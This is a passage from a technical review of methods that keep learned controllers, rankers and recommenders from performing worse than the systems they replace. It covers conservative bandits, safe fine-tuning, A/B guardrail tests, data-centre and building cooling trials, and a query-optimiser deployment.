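*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) extends the constraint to learners that show two items and observe only which one the user prefers. It counts the better of the two items towards the floor. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the constrained learners had no violations across the settings tested, while one unconstrained learner broke the constraint in every setting and another in all but the loosest. The constraint reduced performance most when α was small and there were many items. With α of at least 0.05, or only ten items, one of the constrained learners did as well as its unconstrained counterpart or better. The researchers had tuned the width of the confidence intervals on separate simulated problems, so the absence of violations is evidence only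 for the tuned versions, and an operator may have no realistic simulator to tune on.

### Why the guarantee can't cover every run

All these constraints concern expected rewards. An operator might prefer a guarantee about the money actually earned, but usually no algorithm can give one. Suppose the baseline makes a sale to half of all visitors and a new policy to 60 per cent. If the two policies serve separate visitors, there is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent chance that the new policy fails with its first visitor while the baseline succeeds, which puts the better policy behind after one round. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that even the best possible policy can fall short through bad luck. To allow for luck, the permitted shortfall would have to grow with the square root of time.

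There is an exception when the baseline's reward is fixed and known and no reward can be negative. The learner can then add up the rewards it has received, assume the next trial will earn nothing, and explore only if the total would still be above the floor. Wu and colleagues prove that this works even if an adversary sets the other rewards. But the extra term in their regret bound grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀), which is 400 instead of 20 in the running example. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the increase.

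### When one action spoils the next

In a bandit problem, earlier actions don't affect how well the baseline performs, so the learner can return to it after a bad trial and start accumulating reward to offset further trials. In full reinforcement learning, an action also changes the state of the system. If a shop manager orders too little stock one month, the shelves are empty the next, and the usual ordering rule has to start from there.

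The effect on the budget can be large. Suppose a trial earns nothing and leaves the system in a state where the baseline earns only 0.2 per round for the next 20 rounds. The trial uses 0.45 of the budget, and each of the 20 rounds uses another 0.25, for a total of 5.45. A normal baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget, so the learner needs 109 of them before the trial instead of nine.

Garcelon and colleagues therefore define the learner's performance differently, as the reward that the policies chosen so far would earn on average if run again in the same order from the start. With high probability, this must stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's expected total reward. They do not use a policy's long-run average reward because it ignores the poor state in which the policy may start. They also do not use the average over everything the learner might have done, because the operator sees only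 one history and cannot estimate that average well.

The CUCRL2 algorithm learns a model of the system with a margin of error for each reward and transition. It finds the policy that would do best under favourable assumptions about these uncertainties, then estimates that policy's performance under unfavourable ones. If the total of these cautious estimates for all policies so far, including the new one, is above the floor, the algorithm runs the new policy for a whole episode. Otherwise, it runs the baseline. It must also predict how long the episode might last, so it lets each episode last at most one step longer than the previous one.

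The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, so the system can always recover from a bad action. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an action that permanently destroys a pump. The number of baseline steps can also grow with the square root of time, whereas in a bandit it stays roughly constant. The problem is much easier if the system returns to the same starting state after a fixed number of steps, as in a game with a set number of moves. The number of baseline runs then grows only logarithmically.

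In a simulated stock-control problem with room for six items, the baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. CUCRL2 never broke the constraint in tests averaged over 100 runs. The unconstrained version learned faster but often broke the constraint in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. Each step represents a month, so a full run of 70,000 steps would take more than 5,800 years. The experiment supports the method's logic but doesn't show that it learns fast enough to be useful to a shop.

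In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) call guarantees on the learning process a precondition for deployment and try to provide them for systems too complex to model state by state. Their algorithm estimates each new policy's performance by reweighting runs from earlier policies. On a continuous version of the mountain car problem, the margins of error that the theory required made learning very slow, so they capped them. The capped version never broke the performance constraint in the test, but the constraint was loose (α = 0.5), and the proof no longer covers this version.

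For neural networks, the method replaces the proven intervals with the disagreement among five separately trained estimates. Any learning algorithm can propose policies, which run only if they pass this check. On two simulated robots with α = 0.2, the method met the constraint most of the time. The estimates tended to be too high, so the researchers had to set a stricter internal limit than the one they wanted to meet.

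### The drop after offline training

Many developers train a policy on a log and then let it keep learning in use, a stage called fine-tuning. Performance often falls before it rises, even though fine-tuning seems safer than starting from nothing. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives the example of a hospital whose heating works well but uses too much energy. It would be unacceptable for a learner to make patients uncomfortable while it looked for savings.

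The drop is the worst return during fine-tuning minus the initial performance, divided by the initial performance. A policy that starts at 80 and falls to a worst return of 60 has dropped by 25 per cent. The measure includes chance variation, because even an unchanging policy has some returns below its average. It also compares the learner with the offline policy instead of the old controller. If the old controller scored 100 and the offline policy starts at 110, a fall to 104 counts as degradation by this measure but doesn't break a guarantee of no degradation from the old controller.

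Wang and colleagues sort the proposed causes into three groups. The network may lose what it learned offline as it adjusts to new data. The states and actions it encounters may differ from those in the log, which makes its updates unreliable. It may also overestimate the value of states or actions that the log doesn't cover.

Overestimation can degrade even a policy that starts out optimal. Suppose the offline policy correctly prefers action A, worth 10, to action B, which leads to a state that never appeared in the log. That state is worth 2, but the network assigns it 15, and offline training never corrects the error. When the learner tries B once, it reaches the new state and uses the value of 15 to update its estimate for B. It now prefers B, and performance falls until further experience corrects the estimate.

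Wang and colleagues tested several methods for fine-tuning near-optimal policies, and performance dropped under each method in at least one of two simulated robot tasks. They also fine-tuned policies of different quality with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that explores freely. In two of the three tasks, every policy fell to nearly the level of random actions before recovering. In the third, the better policies dropped further. An operator who starts with a good offline policy therefore risks the largest drop in performance.

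*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured smaller drops with three other methods, including a new one of its own. The average relative drop was between 3.4 and 9.5 when the robot and its surroundings stayed the same, and between 12.7 and 16.3 when the gravity, friction and rewards changed. With the new method, all 24 runs returned to their starting level within 38,000 steps, with a median of 12,000. At one step every five minutes, a cooling plant would take six weeks to complete 12,000 steps and more than four months to complete 38,000.

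That method also needs live trials before fine-tuning starts. It trains 100 policies offline, runs each one once for up to 500 steps and keeps the best five. The trials can add as many as 50,000 steps to the 100,000 used for fine-tuning, and a real operator would suffer the effects of the bad policies being tested.

### Ways to reduce the drop

One remedy is to fine-tune with the same kind of cautious algorithm that trained the policy offline. Wang and colleagues found that three such algorithms largely prevented the drop but often learned much more slowly than SAC. The protection is not reliable. Implicit Q-learning, one of the three, did worse than the other two, and *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning with it lowered performance in most of the simulated robot tasks tested. On a one-legged robot, performance fell sharply but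 then recovered, and after a million steps it was better than at the start.

Jump Start, which Wang and colleagues adapt, keeps the offline policy in control for most of each run and lets the learner take over near the end, when a mistake has little time to do damage. As results improve, the learner takes over earlier. It is hard to decide how much improvement to require before each earlier handover, because the best threshold varies with the task and the quality of the offline policy. Finding it by trial and error in a real hospital would risk the harm to patients that the method is meant to prevent.

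Their automatic version uses off-policy evaluation to decide when to give the learner more control, and it keeps cautiously improving the offline policy. Across nine combinations of robot and dataset, with 15 runs each, it improved performance about as much as SAC, with a much smaller drop. When the offline policy for one robot was already near-optimal, the learner settled at controlling fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps in each run, but it gained control quickly when the offline policy was mediocre.

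Other work focuses on the value estimates that guide learning. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) argues that logs let a learner estimate how good an action is if the old policy makes the later decisions, but fine-tuning needs estimates for the policy being learned. In its experiments, more offline training did not close this gap, and the learner had to get the right estimates from live experience. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a compatible remedy, which is to run the offline policy for a while to collect fresh data and train a new value estimate before fine-tuning begins.

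Many methods hold the learner close to the logged behaviour by training it to imitate the original log, but developers can't always keep that log. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that if imitation training continues without the log, the learner imitates its own recent actions instead. It soon loses the original behaviour and tries a narrower range of actions. Freezing the part of the network that represents the logged behaviour substantially improved fine-tuning across seven groups of simulated tasks.

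How closely the learner should stick to what it learned offline depends on the offline policy and on whether the environment changes. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates the right balance between stability and adaptability to how well the offline policy performs relative to its training data. In four comparisons in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off*, cautious policies averaged 86.2 after fine-tuning on unchanged tasks, and riskier ones averaged 57.2. On changed tasks, the cautious policies averaged 33.8 and the riskier ones 68.2.

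These remedies reduce the drop in experiments, but they don't limit it to a stated size with a stated probability. An operator can add such a limit by running the conservative check of Daoudi and colleagues alongside the learner, with the old controller as the baseline. But for neural networks, that check relies on the same kind of value estimates that cause problems in fine-tuning. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* recommends simpler safeguards for the early stage, either keeping the offline policy available as a fallback or delaying large updates.

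## How do search and recommendation services guard against a drop?

Search and recommendation services can meet a no-degradation requirement more easily than most systems. They record what they showed each user and what the user clicked, so their logs are large. Many treat each search or recommendation as a single decision, which keeps importance weights manageable. They can try a new policy on some users while the rest stay on the old one, then withdraw the new one within hours if it does worse. They have a strong reason to do this, because people who get poor results click less, buy less or leave.

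The problem is harder because a log covers hardly any of the possible rankings. A service that shows 5 out of 100 documents can arrange them in about nine billion ways. The log also contains nothing about new songs, films and products, which arrive all the time.

### Waiting until the bounds separate

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, propose the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA). The old policy serves users while SEA trains a new one on their clicks. After every interaction, SEA computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance and an upper bound on the deployed policy's. It switches to the new policy only when the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound. The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next comparison, and its log covers choices the old policy rarely made.

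Suppose the deployed policy has an estimated click rate of 5.0 per cent and the new one 5.4 per cent, each with a margin of error of 0.3 points. SEA keeps the deployed policy, because the new policy's rate could be as low as 5.1 per cent and the deployed policy's as high as 5.3. It would switch after more data had halved both margins.

Each bound fails at most 5 per cent of the time, so Jagerman and colleagues conclude that SEA has at least a 90 per cent chance of not deploying a worse policy at any given time. But this guarantee covers a single moment, and SEA checks after every interaction. SEA also trains and tests the new policy on the same log, whereas Thomas and colleagues held back a separate test set.

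In tests with simulated clicks on three public collections of search queries, SEA never performed worse than the old ranker. When clicks were nearly random, however, its caution kept it from improving on two of the collections, because it never switched from the old ranker. In that setting, users clicked the most relevant documents 60 per cent of the time and irrelevant ones 40 per cent. An unprotected online learner improved on those two collections but performed worse than the old ranker on the third.

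Jagerman and colleagues also tested a version without confidence bounds, to represent common industry practice. It switches as soon as the new policy's estimate is higher than the old one's. This version was also safe in every test and often improved faster. After 10,000 rounds of one text-classification task, it had given 1,936 more correct answers than the old policy, compared with 1,083 more for SEA.

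These tests may have been too easy to show how useful the bounds are. The researchers trained the old ranker on only 0.1 per cent of the labelled data, which left a lot of room for improvement. With a well-tuned ranker, more candidate policies would be worse than the old one, and a comparison without bounds would be riskier.

### Staying close to the old ranking

SEA chooses between two complete policies, whereas *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) builds caution into training. Its method avoids the problem of nine billion rankings by looking at how much attention each document gets. In the paper's simulations, users always look at the top result, at the second a quarter of the time and at the third a ninth of the time. If the old ranker always put a document third and the new one puts it first,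 each logged click on it therefore counts nine times.

The training looks for the ranking policy with the highest value of

estimated clicks per search − √( (Z/N) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × d )

Here N is the number of logged searches, δ is the error probability, and Z is the total attention a ranking receives, about 1.46 in these simulations. The last term, d, measures how differently the new policy spreads attention over the documents, and equals 1 if nothing has changed.

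With 400 searches and δ = 0.05, the penalty for a policy with d = 2 is 0.11 clicks larger than for one with d = 1. The best possible ranking in the simulation beats the worst by less than 0.15 clicks per search, so almost no change gains enough clicks to offset the penalty. After 40 million searches, the difference in penalty falls to 0.0003 clicks, and the estimated clicks determine the ranking.

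The method matched the old ranker after about 125, 350 and 400 searches on three public datasets. The standard method, which lacks the penalty, needed about 1,100, 10,000 and 11,000. After a billion searches, the two methods performed almost equally well, so the early caution had little effect on long-run performance.

When data are scarce, the evidence that the new ranking is safe comes from simulations, because the formula alone doesn't prove it. At 400 searches, even an exact copy of the old ranking has a penalty of 0.26 clicks, while no ranking in the simulation can get more than 0.44. The policy with the highest score could therefore lose more than half of the clicks without violating the bound.

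The method also assumes that people click on a document if they look at it and find it relevant, and that whether they look depends only on its position. Real users may click on the top result just because they trust the search engine. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) extends the penalty to account for such clicks. It also proposes a second method, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), which assumes nothing about users. PRPO removes the reward for moving a document far from its old position. At one setting, the new ranker gets no extra reward for moving a document from eighth place to above sixth, or from fourth to above third.

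To test PRPO, the researchers simulated users who preferred to click on irrelevant documents. With a fixed limit on how far the new ranker could move from the old one, ranking quality fell by at most about 12, 10 and 20 per cent on the three datasets. The penalty method did much worse because its penalty shrinks as data accumulate, even if the data are misleading. PRPO limited the drop, but prevented it only when set to allow no change from the old ranker.

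A fixed limit on movement also restricts improvement. In the tests with ordinary users, where PRPO performed best, Gupta and colleagues loosened the limit as the log grew. With enough data, this removes the limit and the protection against misleading clicks. An operator must therefore choose between lasting protection and the full gain from a large log.

Gupta (2025) brings the two studies together in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* and concludes that a new ranker can be made at least as good as the one in production. One suggested use is a launch in a new country, where a service has few clicks to learn from. But all the experiments used simulated clicks, and Gupta leaves tests on real users to future work. Both methods also need a ranker that varies its results at random, which some services can't or won't use.

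### Items the log has never seen

A recommendation service has to show new items to find out whether people like them. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a service can do this without a large drop in performance. The researchers built a simulator from public film ratings, with 800 films that the current policy could recommend and 200 new ones. Each learning method got 500,000 records from the current policy and had to keep at least 95 per cent of that policy's performance.

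Two standard methods often fell below this floor. One estimated each film's value from features such as its genre, and did badly when the current policy was already good because it overrated poor films. The other used deliberately low estimates, and often failed when the current policy was poor or mediocre.

The researchers' own method, Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient (Safe OPG), trains on half of the log and computes a lower confidence bound on the other half. If the bound is below the floor, training pushes the policy towards choices that earned rewards in the log. Safe OPG met the floor in these tests across the whole range of current policies. But it uses the second half of the log repeatedly during training, so its stated confidence is approximate.

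Safe OPG hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the current policy was worse than choosing at random. Its lower bound relies on importance sampling, so it assigns zero reward to every recommendation of a film missing from the logs. A policy that otherwise performs like the current one therefore uses up the entire permitted drop if it gives 5 per cent of its recommendations to new films.

Kiyohara and colleagues therefore propose DEPSUE, which spreads the learning over a few deployments and lets later ones use the margin that earlier ones built up. Suppose the current policy scores 100, so the floor is 95. If the first new policy scores 103, the second needs a lower bound above 87 (2 × 95 − 103). If the second then scores 90, the third needs a lower bound above 92 (3 × 95 − 193). This budget works like the one in conservative exploration, but the policy changes two to five times instead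 of continuously. The guarantee covers only the average over all deployments so far, so it allows the second policy to give users a service 10 per cent worse than before.

A harder test involved picking suitable labels for documents from 8,000 known labels and 2,000 new ones. The table shows performance relative to the current policy and the share of choices that went to new labels. The simple rule follows the current policy 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a new label at random.

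| Current policy | Safe OPG (one deployment) | DEPSUE (five deployments) | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 109%, 9.1% new | 103%, 10.8% new | 99%, 5% new |
| Medium | 110%, 3.2% new | 101%, 6.7% new | 98%, 5% new |
| Near-optimal | 104%, 1.1% new | 97%, 2.4% new | 98%, 5% new |

Both standard methods fell below the floor in all 30 runs with each current policy. DEPSUE fell below it in 2 of 30 runs when the current policy was near-optimal, and never otherwise. The simple rule never fell below it. Because 95 per cent of its choices come from the current policy, it can't fall below the floor in expectation when rewards are never negative. With a near-optimal current policy, the simple rule also performed slightly better than DEPSUE and showed twice as many new labels. A service with a good recommender may therefore do best to reserve a small, fixed share of its traffic for new items.

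### Copying the old system first

Personalizer was a Microsoft cloud service that learned which item to show each user of a website or app. Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation* gives October 1, 2026 as its retirement date. In apprentice mode, Personalizer answered every request with the choice the customer's existing system had already made, so the model could learn to predict those choices without changing what anyone saw. Microsoft advised customers to hand control to the model once it matched the existing system 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Reaching that level could take about 50,000 past events.

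Apprentice mode fully protected users while it was on. A good match with the old decisions also showed that the data connections worked and that the model's inputs contained enough information to reproduce most of those decisions. A poor match could reveal missing inputs, for example when human editors had picked a news story for reasons that were not in the data.

Matching most of the old system's choices doesn't show that the model performs at least as well. Suppose the old system converts 5 per cent of visitors into buyers, and the model makes the same choice for 80 per cent of them. If the model's choices for the other 20 per cent convert 2 per cent of them, the overall rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 per cent, which is 12 per cent below the old system's rate. If they convert 8 per cent, the overall rate rises to 5.6 per cent, even though the match rate is still 80 per cent.

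Operators can't use the apprentice log to tell these cases apart, because it contains only the old system's choices. Once the model takes control, it also starts to experiment and optimize for rewards, so its policy soon differs from the one the match rate describes. Microsoft warned that apprentice mode was not an effective way to measure improvement and recommended a live A/B test after the switch.

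### Testing for harm on live users

A company running an A/B test usually hopes to improve one or more success metrics, such as minutes of music played. It may also have guardrail metrics, which the change must not harm. A music service that promotes songs might use podcast listening as a guardrail, in case the extra music replaces podcasts.

Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* describes two ways to test a guardrail at Spotify. Under an inferiority test, the team can release a change unless there is evidence of harm. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any harm is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The non-inferiority test is the live equivalent of a no-degradation guarantee, with the margin as the tolerance.

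The choice between an inferiority test and a non-inferiority test matters most in small experiments. Suppose 5 per cent of users normally make a purchase, the margin allows a drop of 0.05 percentage points, and a new policy lowers the rate by twice that, to 4.9 per cent. With 100,000 users in each group and a 5 per cent error rate, an inferiority test would miss the harm 73 per cent of the time. A non-inferiority test would pass the policy less than 2 per cent of the time, but it would also reject 87 per cent of policies that had no effect.

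A non-inferiority test therefore needs a large sample to be useful. The usual formula for the number of users in each group is

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / m²

where p is the normal purchase rate and m is the margin. The value z₁ = 1.645 limits the chance of passing a policy whose drop is as large as the margin to 5 per cent. The value z₂ = 0.842 gives a policy with no effect an 80 per cent chance of passing, which statisticians call the test's power. The example requires

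2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.0005² ≈ 2.35 million

users in each group. A policy that really improves the rate by 0.05 points needs only a quarter as many users, about 590,000, because it is twice as far from the limit. The requirement is thus hardest on changes that make no difference, such as a rewrite of the software that should leave the service as it was.

The test can reduce sales. If the new policy cut the purchase rate from 5 to 4.5 per cent, 2.35 million users would make 11,750 fewer purchases. An operator can reduce this loss by using a sequential test, which lets them check the results repeatedly as data arrive and stop early if the harm is clear.

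### Many guardrails at once

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule behind Spotify's release recommendations. The rule recommends a release only if all of these hold:

- At least one success metric has significantly improved.
- Every guardrail has passed its non-inferiority test.
- No metric shows a significant deterioration.
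- The experiment has passed its quality checks, for example that each group contains the expected share of users.

The ban on significant deterioration makes this rule stricter than a guarantee that tolerates small drops. In a very large experiment, a drop of 0.02 points could pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05 but still be statistically significant, which would block the release.

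Extra guardrails don't increase the risk of releasing a harmful change. If one guardrail has fallen by more than its margin, the change can go ahead only if that guardrail's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. The other tests can only block the release, so each guardrail can keep the full 5 per cent error rate.

Requiring a change to pass every guardrail can reject good changes. If ten independent guardrails each have 80 per cent power, a harmless change passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰ = 11 per cent of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted 20 per cent failure rate among the tests. With ten guardrails and one success metric, each test needs about 98 per cent power. For the purchase rate in the example, this raises the required sample from 2.35 million to about 5.3 million users per group.

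With 2.35 million users per group, a policy that lowers the purchase rate by half the margin still passes about a third of the time. Such small losses can add up over many releases. A company can check for this by keeping a small group of users on an old version and comparing them with everyone else once a year.

Spotify (2020) already used non-inferiority tests for guardrails on its experimentation platform. According to Schultzberg, new teams usually start with the simpler inferiority tests, and almost all move to non-inferiority tests within a year. Spotify makes some guardrails compulsory for a whole area of the app, so that a single team can't leave them out.

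Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, says guardrails caught regressions in 42 per cent of Spotify's experiments. Rydberg later includes in that figure changes that failed to improve their target, so the share that did harm must be lower. Spotify also sells the testing software that the article promotes. Even so, the figure suggests that internal review is a poor substitute for a live test, because all of these changes had passed review.

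Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that only about 12 per cent of experiments in its two busiest divisions found a clear improvement, while about 64 per cent gave a usable answer of some kind. One reason the rest did not is that there were too few users. Spotify counts a neutral result as usable only if the sample was large enough for every metric, and in one year 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen alone.

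Better statistics can reduce the number of users needed. Rydberg says that adjusting for how each user behaved before the experiment can halve it. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2026) uses the fact that a new policy often makes the same choices as the old one. When both are equally likely to show an item, clicks on it add noise without helping to compare the policies. With groups of equal size, the method multiplies each reward by the new policy's probability of making that choice minus the old policy's, divided by the average of the two. A click therefore counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if the new policy shows the item with probability 0.6 and the old one with 0.4, and zero if the probabilities are equal.

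In simulations with equal groups, this cut the variance by a factor of 19 when the policies were similar, 2.8 when they differed more and 1.1 when they were far apart. A 19-fold cut would reduce the 2.35 million users in the example to about 124,000. A service could therefore test rankers that stay close to the old one, like those of Gupta and colleagues, on far fewer users, if it chooses results partly at random and knows or can estimate the probabilities. This reduction disappears when a purchase follows a long series of recommendations, for the same reason that importance sampling fails on long runs.

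## How have cooling plants and computing systems met the requirement?

Engineers have put learned policies into live use in both cooling plants and computing systems without a formal no-degradation guarantee. They relied on strict limits, trial runs, live comparisons and a quick way back to the old system. Comparing policies is difficult in both fields. A building has only one cooling plant, so it can't run two policies at the same time, as a website can with different users. A database can run the same job under both policies, but the extra runs use a lot of computing resources and their results vary.

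### Learning on a live cooling plant

In 2022, Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls provider Trane reported on live experiments at two sites, a university campus and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The old controller's log was poor training data. That controller, the Sequence of Operations, follows fixed rules, so many settings never changed. Neural networks trained on the log predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather and often made no use of the actions. Their predictions looked accurate but were useless for choosing between actions.

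The team therefore wrote tests based on a few dozen relationships that cooling engineers knew to be true. For example, two chillers use more power than one when the building needs little cooling. A model's score on these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it. The team also trained the final models only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although there was about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller.

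The controller therefore had to learn on the live plant. The facility managers expected it to match the rules within a few weeks, but one reading every five minutes gives only about 300 records a day, or about 6,000 after three weeks of continuous control.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that met the action limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and sensor readings that would follow each one. To be cautious, the controller added the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, a measure of how much they disagreed, to the average prediction. For example, if the chilled water had to stay below 8 °C and the average prediction was 7.6 °C, a standard deviation of 0.3 °C would give 7.9 °C, and the controller would keep the action as a candidate. A standard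 deviation of 0.5 °C would give 8.1 °C, and the controller would discard the action.

The controller usually chose the remaining action with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use. In 5 per cent of decisions, or about 14 a day, it tried a promising but uncertain action to collect more informative data. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

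The limits were hard to write down because the managers had never needed to state them so exactly. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action. The engineers also found that the old controller sometimes took actions forbidden to the new one, so they relaxed those limits. During the experiment, the learned controller met the limits on sensor readings about as often as the old rule-based controller did. In practice, then, the standard for comfort and equipment limits was also relative to the baseline.

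The old rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to hand the plant to the learned controller. The old controller took over again automatically if the learned one broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Staff on either side could also switch off the learned controller if they disliked its recommendations, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. None of the automatic triggers measured energy use, so a controller that wasted energy but stayed within its limits would have kept running until someone noticed and switched it off.

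### Alternating days

Luo and colleagues measured the savings by alternating the two controllers daily for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, this schedule gives each controller every day of the week once a fortnight. They excluded the first two hours after each switch, since the previous controller's effects can carry over. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted each difference by the time spent in that group.

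Matching hours by temperature can change the estimated saving a lot. Suppose the rules use 100 kW in cool hours and 200 kW in hot ones, while the learned controller uses 85 and 190. By chance, 60 per cent of the learned controller's hours are cool, compared with 40 per cent of the rules' hours. The raw averages are then 127 kW for the learned controller and 160 kW for the rules, an apparent saving of 21 per cent. The savings are actually 15 per cent in cool hours and 5 per cent in hot ones, which average 10 per cent because half of all hours are cool.

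The measured savings were about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other. Engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the buildings for the experiment, so Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at a typical plant. A no-degradation test should use the tuned rules as its baseline, because an operator can tune them without installing a learned controller.

The learned controller saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load. It saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity, but still outperformed the rule-based controller. Savings grew during the experiment. The team could not tell whether this came from more data, software fixes or the autumn weather, and had no time to test the parts of the system separately.

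Luo and colleagues report the savings without a margin of error, but a rough one is easy to work out. Suppose that, after matching, energy use still varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. With 45 days for each controller, the standard error of the difference is

10 × √(2/45) = 2.1 percentage points

A saving of 9 per cent is more than four times that, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

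Alternating the old and new controllers day by day can't detect harm that builds up slowly. If the new controller wears out a chiller, the old one has to use the same worn chiller the next day. The plant then uses more energy under both controllers, and the difference between them hardly changes. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years, so an operator also needs to compare the plant's condition before and after the test.

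### Heating a factory and cooling data centres

The learned controller at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt performed worse than the rules in the real plant, even though it also had a fallback. According to Lademann and colleagues, the rules take over if the temperature in the middle of a heat store leaves a set range, which is 45 to 85 °C during production, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature is back in range. This protects the plant from extreme temperatures but doesn't prevent poor performance. The target for the top of the store during production is 70 °C, so the heat supply can fall well short of its target without triggering the fallback.

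The engineers had also limited the controller in advance to three options for each machine, based on the old rules, and required the units that generate heat and electricity to run for at least three hours at a time. These restrictions helped keep the plant stable. In the real plant the units ran for an average of 10.8 hours at a time, close to the 11.2 hours under the rules. Carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour were about 1 per cent lower than under the rules, but energy efficiency was also lower, at 72.4 per cent against 74.7, and cost and heat supply were worse. The controller also left one of the two units idle and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging. Lademann and colleagues warn that such unfamiliar behaviour may put operators off even when a controller performs well.

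In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on logs from a commercial data centre and tested it there for 2,000 hours. The baseline was PID control, a standard method that adjusts a machine according to the gap between a measured value and its target. The learned controller used 14 to 21 per cent less cooling energy than the baseline and broke no safety or operating limits.

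The team tested the policy on anything from one cooling unit to all of them, which is a form of staged release. It also ran each controller for 14 days to check long-term performance. But its comparisons were less closely matched than they would have been if the controllers had run on alternating days. In one pair of two-day runs, the PID data came from mid-May and the learned controller's from the end of June. The team compared energy use relative to the servers' consumption, which accounts for much of the difference in load but not for other changes over the six weeks.

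Zhan and colleagues also compared several learning methods on a test rig with 22 servers. Two of the methods saved energy but performed poorly on thermal safety. One of these was conservative Q-learning, which is cautious when estimating the value of unfamiliar actions. This caution does not keep a room cool unless the temperature limits are included in the problem the method is trained to solve.

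Phaidra (2026), which sells learned cooling controllers, says its system reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned PID control. The tests took place in live data centres during sudden rises in computing load. The company says it and the cloud provider CoreWeave are now extending the system across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled machines. The overshoot figures come from a company press release and do not measure total energy use.

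Such deployments are still a minority. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) reviewed 28 studies of control methods in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*. Eighteen used only simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a production site. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators would save. The best-known figure comes from Google, which reported in 2016 that it had cut cooling energy by up to 40 per cent. Critics faulted that report for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

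Developers now plan more gradual releases. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator based on the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer, proposes a route to live use. After tests on a small physical rig, the controller would run in "shadow mode", receiving live data and computing actions while the old controller stays in charge. It would then control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode can reveal faulty data connections and forbidden actions. Like Microsoft's apprentice mode for recommendations, it can't show how well the new controller would perform, although the plan presents it as a risk-free way to verify performance.

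### One rule at a time

A database query specifies what data a user wants, and a program called a query optimiser decides how to retrieve it. The optimiser chooses, for example, the order in which to combine tables and how to divide the work among machines. A bad choice doesn't change the answer, but it can make the query take far longer.

*Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, a learned system that adjusts the optimiser of SCOPE, Microsoft's internal data-processing system. SCOPE ran hundreds of thousands of jobs a day, and more than 60 per cent were recurring jobs that ran the same operations on new data. Its optimiser had 256 rules, and the baseline was their default on-off settings. Users had overridden these defaults by hand in up to 9 per cent of jobs, which suggests that the defaults could be improved.

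An earlier version tried 1,000 random combinations of settings for each job. Some jobs finished up to 90 per cent faster, but in the worst case resource use doubled, and engineers couldn't tell which setting was to blame. Zhang and colleagues write that regressions are unacceptable for critical workloads, because users expect predictable performance. QO-Advisor therefore changes at most one rule per job, which makes a bad change easy to identify and undo. Each change has to get through four steps:

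1. A learned model picks a rule to switch on or off, from an average of about ten that could affect the job.
2. The optimiser recompiles the job with the change and estimates its cost. QO-Advisor drops the change if the estimate is not lower.
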